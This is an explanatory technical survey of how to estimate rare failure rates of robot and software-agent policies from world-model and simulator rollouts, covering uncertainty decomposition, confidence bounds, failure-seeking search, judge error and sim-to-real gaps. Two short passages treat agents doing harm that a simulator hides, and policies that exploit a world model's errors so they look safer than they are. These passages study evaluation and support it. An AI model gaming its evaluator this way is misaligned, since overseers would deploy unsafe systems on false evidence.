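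Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more data from the same source. Suppose heavy boxes in the warehouse either always slip or never slip, with even odds, and all the recordings show light boxes. A million more recordings of light boxes would not change those odds, but lifting one heavy box would settle the question. Young also shows that if heavy boxes make up a small share η of the recordings, the recordings help very little until their number approaches 1/η. If only one recording in 10,000 shows a heavy box, the company would do better to lift some heavy boxes.

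### Error that all the models share

Neither part of the variance reliably reveals an error that every model makes. The five models have the same architecture, learn from the same recordings and probably share a judge of success. If no recording shows damp cardboard, all five may predict that damp boxes hold together.

Suppose the real failure rate is 10%. The five models' estimates are then off by 9, 8, 9, 8 and 4 percentage points, and their average squared error is 0.0061. The disagreement among the models, which the company has already measured, accounts for 0.0025 of this. The other 0.0036 is the square of the 6-point gap between the pooled estimate and the real failure rate. No number of rollouts would reveal this gap, because the simulated data don't include the real failure rate.

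Depeweg and colleagues must assume that the true system is a draw from their distribution over models to treat their epistemic term as an estimate of model error. Without that assumption, the models can agree and still be wrong. Young proves that under some kinds of training, ensemble disagreement shrinks to zero while the actual epistemic uncertainty stays the same. An evaluator therefore has to test whether disagreement tracks error in their own ensemble.

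Shared error can also make the environment look more random than it is. A network that outputs a bell curve learns its variance from the size of its own mistakes. During training, PETS minimises, for each number in the state,

(μ − s)²/σ² + log σ²

where s is the recorded value and μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance. For a given μ, the best σ² is the average squared error, which includes both the real noise and the square of any systematic mistake in μ. If every member makes that mistake, it enlarges the supposedly aleatoric part and leaves the disagreement small.

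*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, so its prediction there was wrong, yet it reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty.

They also found that ensembles miss part of the variance that comes from having a limited dataset. Training ten networks on the same data with different random starts measures only the effect of those starts. For comparison, they generated 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, and these 200 networks varied more than the ensemble had indicated. Training each member on its own resample of the data, as PETS does, should help, but in their tests it still underestimated the variance.

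*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) explains that some researchers call shared error aleatoric, because unlimited data would not remove it from a given class of models, while others call it epistemic, because a better class of models would remove it. Jiménez and colleagues also call it epistemic. They recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking separately for bias on data the models have not seen. For the warehouse, that means comparing the predicted failure rate with the rate in some real trials, including a few with damp boxes.

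## How many rollouts are needed, and can rare failures be found faster?

Even if the world model reproduced the warehouse exactly, its rollouts would be only a sample of possible outcomes. The error in the company's risk estimate would then depend on the number of rollouts and how rare failures are.

Policy B from the earlier comparison returns −45 with probability 0.001 and 5 otherwise. The chance that 100 independent rollouts of B contain no disaster is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 90%. In that case all 100 returns are 5, every measure of spread is zero, and B looks the same as a policy that cannot fail.

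### How much a clean batch proves

Suppose n rollouts produce no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100 rollouts, the limit is 2.95%, so a clean batch of 100 is compatible with a robot that drops one box in 34. To support a failure rate of 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 rollouts without a single failure. If one rollout fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

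Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more rollouts than showing that it is below some limit. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about 10%, the company would need around 100 failures, which would take around 100,000 rollouts.

Tail averages have the same problem. A 5% CVaR estimated from 100 rollouts is the average of the five lowest returns. B's true 5% CVaR is 4, but a batch with no disasters gives an estimate of 5, and a batch with one gives −5. The estimates average 4 over many batches, though no batch of this size can give exactly 4. With 10,000 rollouts, the estimate averages the 500 lowest returns and usually lands within about 0.3 of the true value.

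### Bounds that hold for any distribution

Vincent and colleagues give a bound for each of four statistics. The evaluator chooses an error rate δ, such as 5%, and the bound is wrong in at most that share of batches, whatever the distribution of costs.

The bound on failure probability is the largest q for which the probability of k or fewer failures in n rollouts is at least δ. With k = 0, this is the formula above. For the warehouse robot's 40 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the bound is about 5.2%, so even accounting for sampling error alone, the failure rate could be noticeably above the observed 4%.

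For value at risk, the evaluator sorts the costs and uses the binomial distribution to decide which one to pick. This takes at least 59 rollouts at the 5% level with 95% confidence.

The bounds on expected cost and CVaR need one more input, the worst possible cost. Without it, a tiny probability of an enormous cost could hide outside any finite sample and push the true average above any proposed bound. The calculation uses a margin:

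ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With confidence 1 − δ, the observed share of rollouts below any given cost exceeds the true share by at most ε. The bound therefore moves a share ε of the rollouts from the lowest costs to the worst possible cost. For 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, ε is about 3.9%. That hardly matters for an average over all rollouts, but it makes up more than three quarters of a 5% tail.

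The table applies the four bounds to policy B, with −45 as the worst possible return and a batch of 1,000 rollouts that happens to contain one disaster.

| Statistic | True value | Bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4.95 | at least 3.0 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 5 | at least 5 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 4 | at least −35 |
| Chance of a return below 0 | 0.1% | at most 0.47% |

The CVaR bound is correct but almost useless here. With fewer than 600 rollouts, it would equal the worst possible return, and raising it above 0 would take about 100,000 rollouts. When Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated robots with batches of 100 rollouts, they likewise found that the bounds on VaR and failure probability were quite tight and the other two were somewhat loose.

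Choosing between policies weakens the guarantee. Suppose the company tests ten versions of its policy and deploys the one with the lowest bound. That version may have won because of a lucky batch of rollouts, and in the worst case the confidence falls from 95% to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). To restore 95% confidence, each bound must hold with about 99.5% confidence. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% then takes about 5,300 rollouts without a failure for each version, instead of 3,000.

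The rollouts must also be independent. Running the five models from the same 200 starting scenes did not give 1,000 independent trials, because an unusual scene would affect all five models.

These bounds apply to a learned world model as well as to a physics simulator, but they cover performance only in the simulator that produced the rollouts. Vincent and colleagues also give versions that allow for a stated mismatch with reality. If the real failure rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher than the simulated one, 3,000 rollouts without a failure support an upper limit of 2.1% on the real rate, and a million would lower that limit only to about 2%. The allowance has to be based on evidence from outside the simulator, such as real trials.

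### Computing model disagreement with a recursion

Estimating how much the mean return varies between plausible models also takes many rollouts, because nested sampling runs a full batch in each model. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) derive a recursion that avoids this sampling. They call it an uncertainty Bellman equation, after the standard Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

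Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under one model, V̄(s) its average over all plausible models, and p̄ the average of their transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, the variance of V(s) across models is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ p̄(s′|s) U(s′)

u(s) = Var_p̄[V̄(s′)] − E_p[Var_p[V(s′)]]

Here γ is a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and s′ is the next state. The first term of u is the variance of the next state's value under the averaged model, and the second is the average variance within the individual models. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variance due to uncertainty about the dynamics at this one step. The recursion adds up these contributions along the possible paths.

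For example, suppose a robot has to grip a box and then place it. Half the plausible models give the grip an 80% chance of success and half give it 100%. The chance of placing the box is split the same way, independently of the grip, and γ is 1. Once the robot is holding the box, its chance of success is either 0.8 or 1, so U, the variance across models, is 0.01. For the grip, u = 0.0729 − 0.0656 = 0.0073. The robot gets as far as placing the box 90% of the time on average, so at the start U = 0.0073 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0163. The four combinations give overall success rates of 64%, 80%, 80% and 100%, and their variance is also 0.0163.

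The older recursion of Zhou, Li and Wang gives 0.0171 in this example and overestimates the variance by about 36% in a small example by Luis and colleagues.

The new equation is exact only if the models' errors in different states are independent, which the older recursion also assumes, and if no trial visits a state twice. Including the time step in the state satisfies the second condition. When Luis and colleagues used neural networks, the local term they needed was often around 0.001, too small to train a network on, so they replaced it with the disagreement among several value estimates. In theory, this gives an upper bound on the variance instead of its exact value.

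U describes only the mean return, which is a more basic limitation for risk assessment. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 trials in every model, U is zero. The evaluator still has to run enough trials to see the disaster, or search for it.

### Steering a video model toward a failure

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which is the search for individual trials that fail, from failure-probability estimation, which measures how common such trials are.

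StressDream, by Seo and colleagues, is a falsification method for diffusion models. It searches for initial noise that produces a failure, since all the variation in these models comes from that noise. The evaluator describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The world model generates a video from random noise, and a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) scores whether the event occurs. The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Because this score changes smoothly with the pixels, the program can compute which pixel changes would raise it (the gradient), adjust the noise accordingly and generate again. To save memory, the program applies this gradient directly to the noise instead of tracing it back through the 50 denoising steps.

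Without a further constraint, the search tends to find noise unlike any the model was trained on, and the resulting videos are implausible. Seo and colleagues therefore keep the noise in the "typical set", the region where nearly all random draws land. When D is large, a vector of D independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to √D, even though the probability density is highest at zero. StressDream penalises noise whose length is wrong, whose components are correlated, or whose strength is uneven across spatial frequencies.

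The first test of StressDream used a toy car that moves at constant speed and whose steering command has a 20% chance of reversing at every step. The car fails if it enters a circle with a 25 cm radius. Because the researchers knew the true rules, they could simulate 10,000 runs for each of 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering sequence. They labeled a combination dangerous if any run entered the circle. StressDream identified most of the dangerous combinations and rarely flagged a safe one. Taking the worst of ten random rollouts often missed possible failures. Without the typical-set penalties, the search wrongly found failures in many safe combinations.

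The driving test used Vista, a model that generates 2.5 seconds of front-camera video and had been given extra training on data that included collisions. The test set had 100 scenes with events such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging, and 200 scenes from just before a crash. With the same number of generated videos, steering produced the named event more reliably than picking the best random sample. On five examples of rare events, 20 steering steps also did better than the best of 40 random videos.

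For robot arms, Seo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World further on successes and failures in six tasks. They then replayed the actions from 100 recorded failures in the model and asked people to judge whether each generated video also showed a failure. Steering raised recall, the share of real failures that the model reproduced, from 54% to 94%.

A method that predicted failure every time would have a recall of 100%, so it matters how often steering raises false alarms. StressDream also produced failures for some recorded successes. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, since a risky action can succeed by luck. This is reasonable, but a single recording per action cannot show whether the action was risky. Better evidence comes from the toy car, where the true answer is known, and from scenes with a closed coffee bag or a bag of sticky sweets, in which steering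 did not produce a spill.

They then used the results to improve a policy. They had 40 successful demonstrations for each task and steered the world model toward failure on each one. Demonstrations whose steered rollout failed got a weight of 0.1 in training, and the rest got a weight of 1. Over 20 trials per task, the resulting policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained with equal weights. Even if some of the alarms were false, they evidently helped identify which demonstrations to imitate.

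### What a steered failure does and doesn't establish

A steered video of a spill shows that a spill is possible under the model, but not how likely it is. Keeping the noise typical makes the starting point look like an ordinary draw, but the share of ordinary draws that would lead to a spill remains unknown. The search could return the same video whether the bag spills in one draw out of three or one in a million. The toy car's labels have the same limitation, because one failure in 10,000 runs and 5,000 failures in 10,000 runs both count as "dangerous".

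A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it only makes small changes to its starting noise and might miss failures that need very different noise. Steering one driving video also takes about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, compared with one or two minutes for an ordinary video. The evaluator has to name the failure in advance, so a search for dropped boxes would not look for a robot that blocks a fire exit.

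The search cannot find kinds of events that the model has not learned to generate. Seo and colleagues could not steer the original version of Vista, which had no collision training, into a crash. In one example, the other car vanished as the two vehicles came close. This version's steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the version with collision training. The researchers count this as evidence that the method does not invent events. For someone assessing risk, it also means that a search in a model trained only on safe driving can find no crashes even when the policy is unsafe.

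Zhang and colleagues found that world models could misrepresent which failures occurred even when their success rates tracked the real ones.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample, then weights the results to correct for this. If a scene has probability P in the warehouse and the evaluator draws it with probability q, its result gets the weight W = P/q. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed rollouts divided by the total number of rollouts.

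Suppose 1% of boxes are heavy, the robot drops 10% of those, and it never drops a light one. The true failure rate is 0.1%. The company runs 1,000 rollouts, half of them with heavy boxes, and sees about 50 failures. Each rollout with a heavy box gets an importance weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 50,000 rollouts to be as precise.

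In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues used this method on a four-legged robot in a physics simulator. The robot failed about once in 2,800 rollouts, so finding 100 failures by ordinary sampling would have taken about 280,000 rollouts. They trained a small network to predict which terrain was dangerous, then ran about 120,000 rollouts in which that terrain appeared more often. When they compared two policies on the same random seeds, only the older policy failed in 681 cases, and only the newer one failed in 335.

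The estimate is right on average as long as every scene that can occur has some chance of selection. But if a few rollouts carry most of the weight, the estimate depends mainly on those few. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm, and the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², was only 12.44. They estimated that the original policy fails 11% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

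The evaluator can also be wrong about where failures occur. If damp light boxes fail too but the company hardly ever draws them, most batches will miss them and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional batch will include one with a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, warns that an estimate can be badly wrong in this way even when the sample contains many failures of other kinds.

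*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with importance weights. The method generates many samples together and pushes each one toward the rare event at every denoising step. After each push, it updates the sample's weight to reflect how much less likely the unsteered model was to make the same move. When a few samples hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops others. The final weights give an estimate that is correct on average for the model being sampled, and poor steering only makes that estimate noisier.

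They tested this on a model that generates monthly climate maps, looking for unusually hot and dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest. For events with probabilities from about 3 in 1,000 down to 14 in a million, the estimates were on average within 4% of reference values from about 10 million ordinary samples. The method needed 9 to 1,413 times less computation than ordinary sampling, with the largest reduction for the rarest event.

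Applying this to the warehouse would take more work. Subedi and colleagues define an event by a number calculated from a single map, such as a region's average temperature. A robot trial consists of many generated clips, with the policy reacting to each, and a second model has to judge whether the box fell. Even if this worked, the result would be a probability under the world model, which can differ from the real probability. For the version of Vista with no collision training, more computation would probably give a more precise but still wrong estimate that crashes almost never happen.

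## How well do simulated trials predict real performance?

The maximum gap between the simulated and real failure rates depends on the world model's errors. If those errors are small at every step, the gap has a provable upper limit.

### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance e of the real one in every state the policy reaches, then the model's failure probability over H steps differs from the real one by at most H times e.

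To prove this, start a real and a simulated trial from the same state. Two distributions that are e apart allow paired draws that match with probability at least 1 − e. While all the draws have matched, the policy has received the same observations in both trials and chooses the same action (if it acts randomly, give it the same random numbers in both). The chance that the trials separate at any given step is therefore at most e, and the chance that they separate at all is at most H times e. Trials that never separate have the same outcome, so

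|P_real(failure) − P_sim(failure)| ≤ H·e

With e = 0.001 and 200 steps, the limit is 20 percentage points, so a simulated failure rate of 4% is compatible with any real rate up to 24%. If the gripper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at every step and the model leaves this out, the real failure rate is 1 − 0.96 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 21%, which is close to that maximum. To keep the error within one point, e would have to be at most 0.00005. Estimates of the tail are even less reliable, because a 20-point error is four times the size of a 5% tail. The worst 5% of real trials could therefore consist entirely of accidents that the model never generates.

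For video models, e is also very hard to measure. A generated frame never matches a camera frame exactly, so the pixels of the simulated and real trials differ from the first generated frame, even if the box lands in the right place. The model then predicts later frames from its own imperfect ones, although it learned from real ones. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows this turning a bowl into a shapeless blob within seconds. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested several video models over 40 seconds and found that some that produced plausible short clips later failed to keep the viewpoint or the objects' identities consistent.

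The actual error may be far below the limit, because a closed-loop policy can correct for a cup that is slightly out of place, and some errors cancel out. Measuring the error requires real trials.

### Google DeepMind's Veo study

The Gemini Robotics Team ran more than 1,600 real trials for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published in December 2025. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras from the current images and the robot's planned poses. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag.

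For ordinary conditions, the team prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated trial began with the real robot's first camera images and ran in closed loop for eight seconds. People then judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and simulated and real success rates had a strong linear relationship. But the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, so failure rates taken directly from the model would have been too high.

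The team then changed the scenes with an image editor and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, though this estimate is rough because it rests on so few conditions. The simulated rates were again too low. The team also compared five policies under each change, and the predictions worked best for the cloth and the toys. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

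The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy instead reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

To find unsafe behaviour, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept those in which neither the picture nor the request alone showed what was safe. In one simulated trial, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team staged both scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour. These results show that the model can reveal real hazards before anyone is at risk, but they don't include a false-alarm rate or an estimate of how often such accidents would happen.

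The team lists several limits. The model has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Generating consistent views from several cameras for a minute or more remains unsolved. The evaluation also depended on human judges, and faster video generation would make it easier to scale.

### What the ranking metrics leave out

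The Veo study and many others report two metrics. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of simulated and real success rates lie to a straight line. With xᵢ for the real rate of policy i and yᵢ for its simulated rate,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, whatever its slope or height.

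Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in how simulation ranks policies. For each policy, the evaluator finds the others that simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and records the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

Both metrics can be perfect while the failure rates are badly wrong:

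| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 40% | 4% |

Here r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but every policy fails ten times as often in reality as in simulation. A company that accepts failure rates up to 5% would approve all four policies based on the simulated trials, even though their real failure rates are all above 5%.

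The choice of policies also affects the metrics. A high correlation is easier to reach when the policies vary widely in ability. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates ranged from 29% to 85% in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. A baseline video model reached a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. It put the best policy's failure rate at about 33% instead of 15%. MMRV is always low when the policies have similar success rates. If three versions of the warehouse policy fail 3%, 4% and 5% of the time, even a completely reversed ranking gives an MMRV below 0.02.

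For a risk estimate, the mean absolute error in the success rate is more informative. It was 8.3 points for that baseline and 2.8 for the model that *PrimeSim* introduces. Absolute values are needed because positive and negative errors can cancel when averaged. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a conventional simulator as the reference, the mean signed error across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty was 0.42 points, while the mean absolute error was 7.08.

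### Other comparisons with real robots

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported some of the closest agreement so far between simulated and real results. Its model, HF-WM, was used to evaluate six general-purpose policies on the same 90 real sessions, for 540 trials in total. The correlation was 0.983 and the mean absolute error was 2.41 points. MMRV was 0.002, entirely because two policies that tied in simulation differed by one success in reality.

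However, this was an open-loop test, which replayed the robot's actions from the real sessions. Those actions may reveal part of the outcome, since a robot that misses an object will often reach for it again. An average error of 2.41 percentage points is small for comparing policies, but it is more than half the failure rate of a robot that fails 4% of the time.

Bardhan and colleagues ran a smaller closed-loop test. They compared three policies on three tasks, with 5 real and 11 simulated trials per combination, and scored how far the robot got through the steps of each task. Their model had a correlation of 0.822 and an MMRV of 0.006, compared with 0.796 and 0.053 for Ctrl-World, the model they started from. Tasks tended to be easier in both models than in reality. The real scores are also imprecise, since each combination had only five real trials.

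*RoboWorld* used closed-loop trials on a larger scale, with 4,186 rollouts of eight policies. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real trials, but they measure progress from 0 to 5, so they don't give a failure rate. The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard. This suggests that the ranking of the policies hardly changed in the model, but nobody ran the robots in those places, so the result can't confirm that the ranking would hold there.

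The direction of the error varies between models. Simulated success rates were too low in the Veo study. They were slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which compared four kinds of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions per task. *GroundedDream* (2026) found two models that overestimated success most for the weakest policies, again with a conventional simulator as the reference. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a correction from another study. Some real trials with the company's own robot could provide a correction, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the benefit of combining real and simulated trials depends on how well simulated outcomes predict those of matching real trials.

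### Errors made by the judge

The simulated failure rate also depends on who or what scores the videos. People scored them in the Veo study, but many evaluations use a vision-language model because watching thousands of videos takes too long.

*OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 in this role on 100 videos of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 recognised 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. If p is a policy's true success rate, a judge with these error rates reports a success rate of

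0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

Even with a perfect world model, this judge would report a success rate of about 64% for a robot that succeeds 96% of the time, so a failure rate of 4% would appear as about 36%. Because the formula is linear, the judge's errors would not change the correlation or the ranking of the policies, so these metrics could again look excellent while the failure rates are wrong.

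An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula, provided those rates are the same for generated videos. They probably differ, because generated videos contain faults that real ones don't. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes three of these faults in its instructions to the judge: objects that move although the gripper hasn't quite touched them, objects that keep moving toward the goal after the gripper has let go, and sudden jumps to the finished state. The judge must state what caused the outcome before deciding whether the robot succeeded.

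Faults in the video can also make a good policy look bad. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes, a judge that scores only success or failure will record a failure. *RoboWorld* gives partial credit for the progress made before the fault, which raised the rank correlation with the real leaderboard from 0.922 to 0.970. Partial credit still doesn't show whether the robot would have finished the job.

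Newer and specially trained judges make fewer mistakes, but still too many to measure rare failures reliably. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict on 209 of 256 reference videos, which contained no world-model errors. If a robot fails 4% of the time, a judge that is wrong 18% of the time makes more than four mistakes for every real failure. *GigaWorld-1* trained a judge on human ratings, and it gave the same score as people, from 0 to 3, for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. In the same paper, ratings from a vision-language model that was simply asked to judge the physical interactions had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how well the world models worked as evaluators.

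For the warehouse, people could watch all 40 rollouts that the judge marked as failures and a random sample of the 960 it marked as successes. The sample would help them catch any dropped boxes the judge missed, which would make the robot look safer than it is.

### Average success is not the same as spread

The Veo study, *RoboWorld*, Tu et al. and Bardhan et al. all test how well simulated trials predict policies' average success or progress and their ranking, but not whether the spread of rollouts matches the spread of repeated real trials.

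With pass-or-fail scores, a correct success rate implies a correct overall variance. But a policy with a 4% failure rate could fail every time in 40 of 1,000 scenes and never in the rest, or it could have a 4% chance of failing in each scene. A world model could predict the 4% rate correctly and still get the distribution of failures across scenes wrong.

To check the spread, an evaluator would have to repeat real trials from the same starting scene and compare the results with repeated rollouts from that scene. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in their benchmark of predicted failures, but they use conventional simulators instead of real trials. They ran each policy on each task another 50 times from the same initial scenes to measure how much two sets of reference trials differ, which gives a baseline for judging the world model. However, they compare the reasons for failure and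 the stages at which it happens, not the spread of returns.

Single pairs of trials are harder to interpret. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time from a given scene, two independent trials from that scene have the same outcome only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Even a perfect simulator would therefore disagree with reality in 42% of pairs. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares a small robot arm with a simulation of it, paired trials agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. How much of the disagreement was due to chance can't be determined from the agreement rate alone. But 57 of the disagreements were successes only in simulation, and 10 were successes only in reality. Chance would have split them about evenly, so the simulation was too easy.

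### Language models that simulate software

Some AI agents work through software, sending emails, editing files and making payments, and testing them on real accounts can do damage. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate the tools. Given a tool's description and the agent's command, GPT-4 generated a response that the tool might return, and a second language model assessed whether the agent had done anything risky. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could happen in reality.

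More recent work measures how faithful such simulators are. A basic difficulty is that the simulator has no access to the state of the real environment. For this reason, the instructions for one judge in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tell it to check session-specific details only for format and plausibility. If an agent lists a folder's contents, the simulator has to make up the files. The test can then show whether the agent deletes files carelessly, but not whether it would delete important files in the real environment.

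Simulators can also get the rules wrong. *GlobeBench* (2026) describes cases from an earlier benchmark, *EnvSimBench* (2026), in which the simulator invented a constraint and blocked an action the real environment would have accepted. In a safety test, this could hide a serious failure. If an agent tried to erase a customer database and received an invented error message, it would appear to have done no harm. *EnvSimBench* also cites a 2025 finding that language models predict program results less accurately as the number of interdependent changes grows. Long software tasks may therefore have the same problem as long robot rollouts.

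Records of real behaviour help make simulations more accurate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools based only on documentation with ones that also drew on records of how the real tools respond. The documentation-only tools returned generic error messages, while those that also used records reproduced the servers' specific error codes. On two text-similarity measures, the responses from the tools that used records were about three times as close to the real ones.

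How accurate a simulator must be depends on its purpose. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulated weather service need not report the actual weather to teach an agent to choose the right tool and read the answer. But an evaluator who wants to estimate the probability of failure needs errors, permissions and side effects to appear in the simulation about as often as they do in reality.

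Spread also means something different here, because a real file system normally returns the same output for the same command in the same state. If a language model simulating one returns ten different outputs, the variation comes from its sampling settings and from missing information about the files. The evaluator can remove much of it by supplying the actual file list.

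## Why do world models predict success for actions that fail?

Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper closes 3 cm to one side of a box and then rises. In reality, it comes up empty. But in nearly every recording where the gripper closed and rose, a box rose with it, so the world model generates a video of the box going up. If this happens in all 1,000 rollouts, the returns have zero variance, and the bound for a batch with no failures puts the failure rate of this grasp below 0.3%, when it is actually 100%.

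Optimism is a world model's tendency to predict success for actions that fail in reality. Let b be the share of failing actions for which the model predicts success, and f the real failure rate. If the model makes no mistakes about successful actions, the simulated failure rate is

f_sim = f(1 − b)

With f = 20% and b = 80%, the predicted failure rate is 4%. The company's 40 failures in 1,000 rollouts could therefore come from a robot that fails one time in five. The variance of the outcomes also falls, from 0.16 to 0.0384, so the robot looks safer and more consistent than it is.

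Optimism, or predicting success for actions that fail, is one kind of *hallucination*. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses that term for any output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, which can happen when a model extrapolates beyond its data. Optimism is more dangerous for a risk estimate than most hallucinations because its errors all overstate success, so averaging over rollouts doesn't cancel them.

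### Too few failures in the recordings

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, trace optimism to robot datasets, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. People who collect the data often filter out the failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data behaves roughly like a product of two factors:

p(v | x, a) ∝ p_prior(v | x) · p_residual(v | x, a)

Here v is the generated video, x the first image and a the action. The first factor describes what usually happens in similar scenes, and the second adjusts it for the action. Suppose the scene alone makes a successful lift 99 times as likely as a failed one, and the misplaced grasp shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of 20. The model will still show a successful lift in 99/119, or about 83%, of its rollouts. The driving model that could not generate a crash until it had trained on collisions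 is an extreme case.

The training objective of video models may add to the problem. *GroundedDream* points out that it usually gives every part of the image equal weight, although the few pixels where the gripper meets the object often decide the outcome. A video in which the gripper misses a cup but the cup rises anyway can therefore have almost the same training error as a correct one. With continued ordinary training, the pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at ranking successful actions above failed ones.

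### One action for each situation

Adding failures to the recordings may not be enough if each situation appears with only one action. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Let π(x) be the only action recorded in situation x, and let g(x, a) be any predictor of success. The predictor h(x) = g(x, π(x)) ignores the action it receives, but it gives the same answer as g on every recorded example. The two therefore have the same training error, and the data provide no basis for choosing g over h. If dented boxes fell in the recordings and intact ones didn't, a model could learn to use only the dents to predict whether a box will fall, and so predict the same result for every grasp.

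Two recordings of the same situation, one with an action that works and one with an action that fails, give a predictor that ignores the action a higher loss than one that uses it. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both recordings the same probability of success. Its best prediction is 50%, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per example under the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

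The proof shows only that a model can fit the data while ignoring the action, and a real network may still learn something about actions from similar situations. But at least one released model seems to have learned very little. Xu and colleagues took 40 recorded episodes of a two-armed robot and froze the actions, reversed their order, or opened both grippers. The model's predicted probability of success changed by less than 0.01. Nobody ran the altered actions, but a robot that stands still presumably doesn't finish its task.

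### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Using the world model to choose or train a policy makes false predictions of success more likely. Suppose 100 candidate policies each fail 20% of the time, and the model's errors in estimating their failure rates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The candidate that looks best will typically seem to fail only about 7.5% of the time, because the lowest of 100 such draws is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Training a policy inside the model exploits such errors far more thoroughly than choosing among 100 candidates does.

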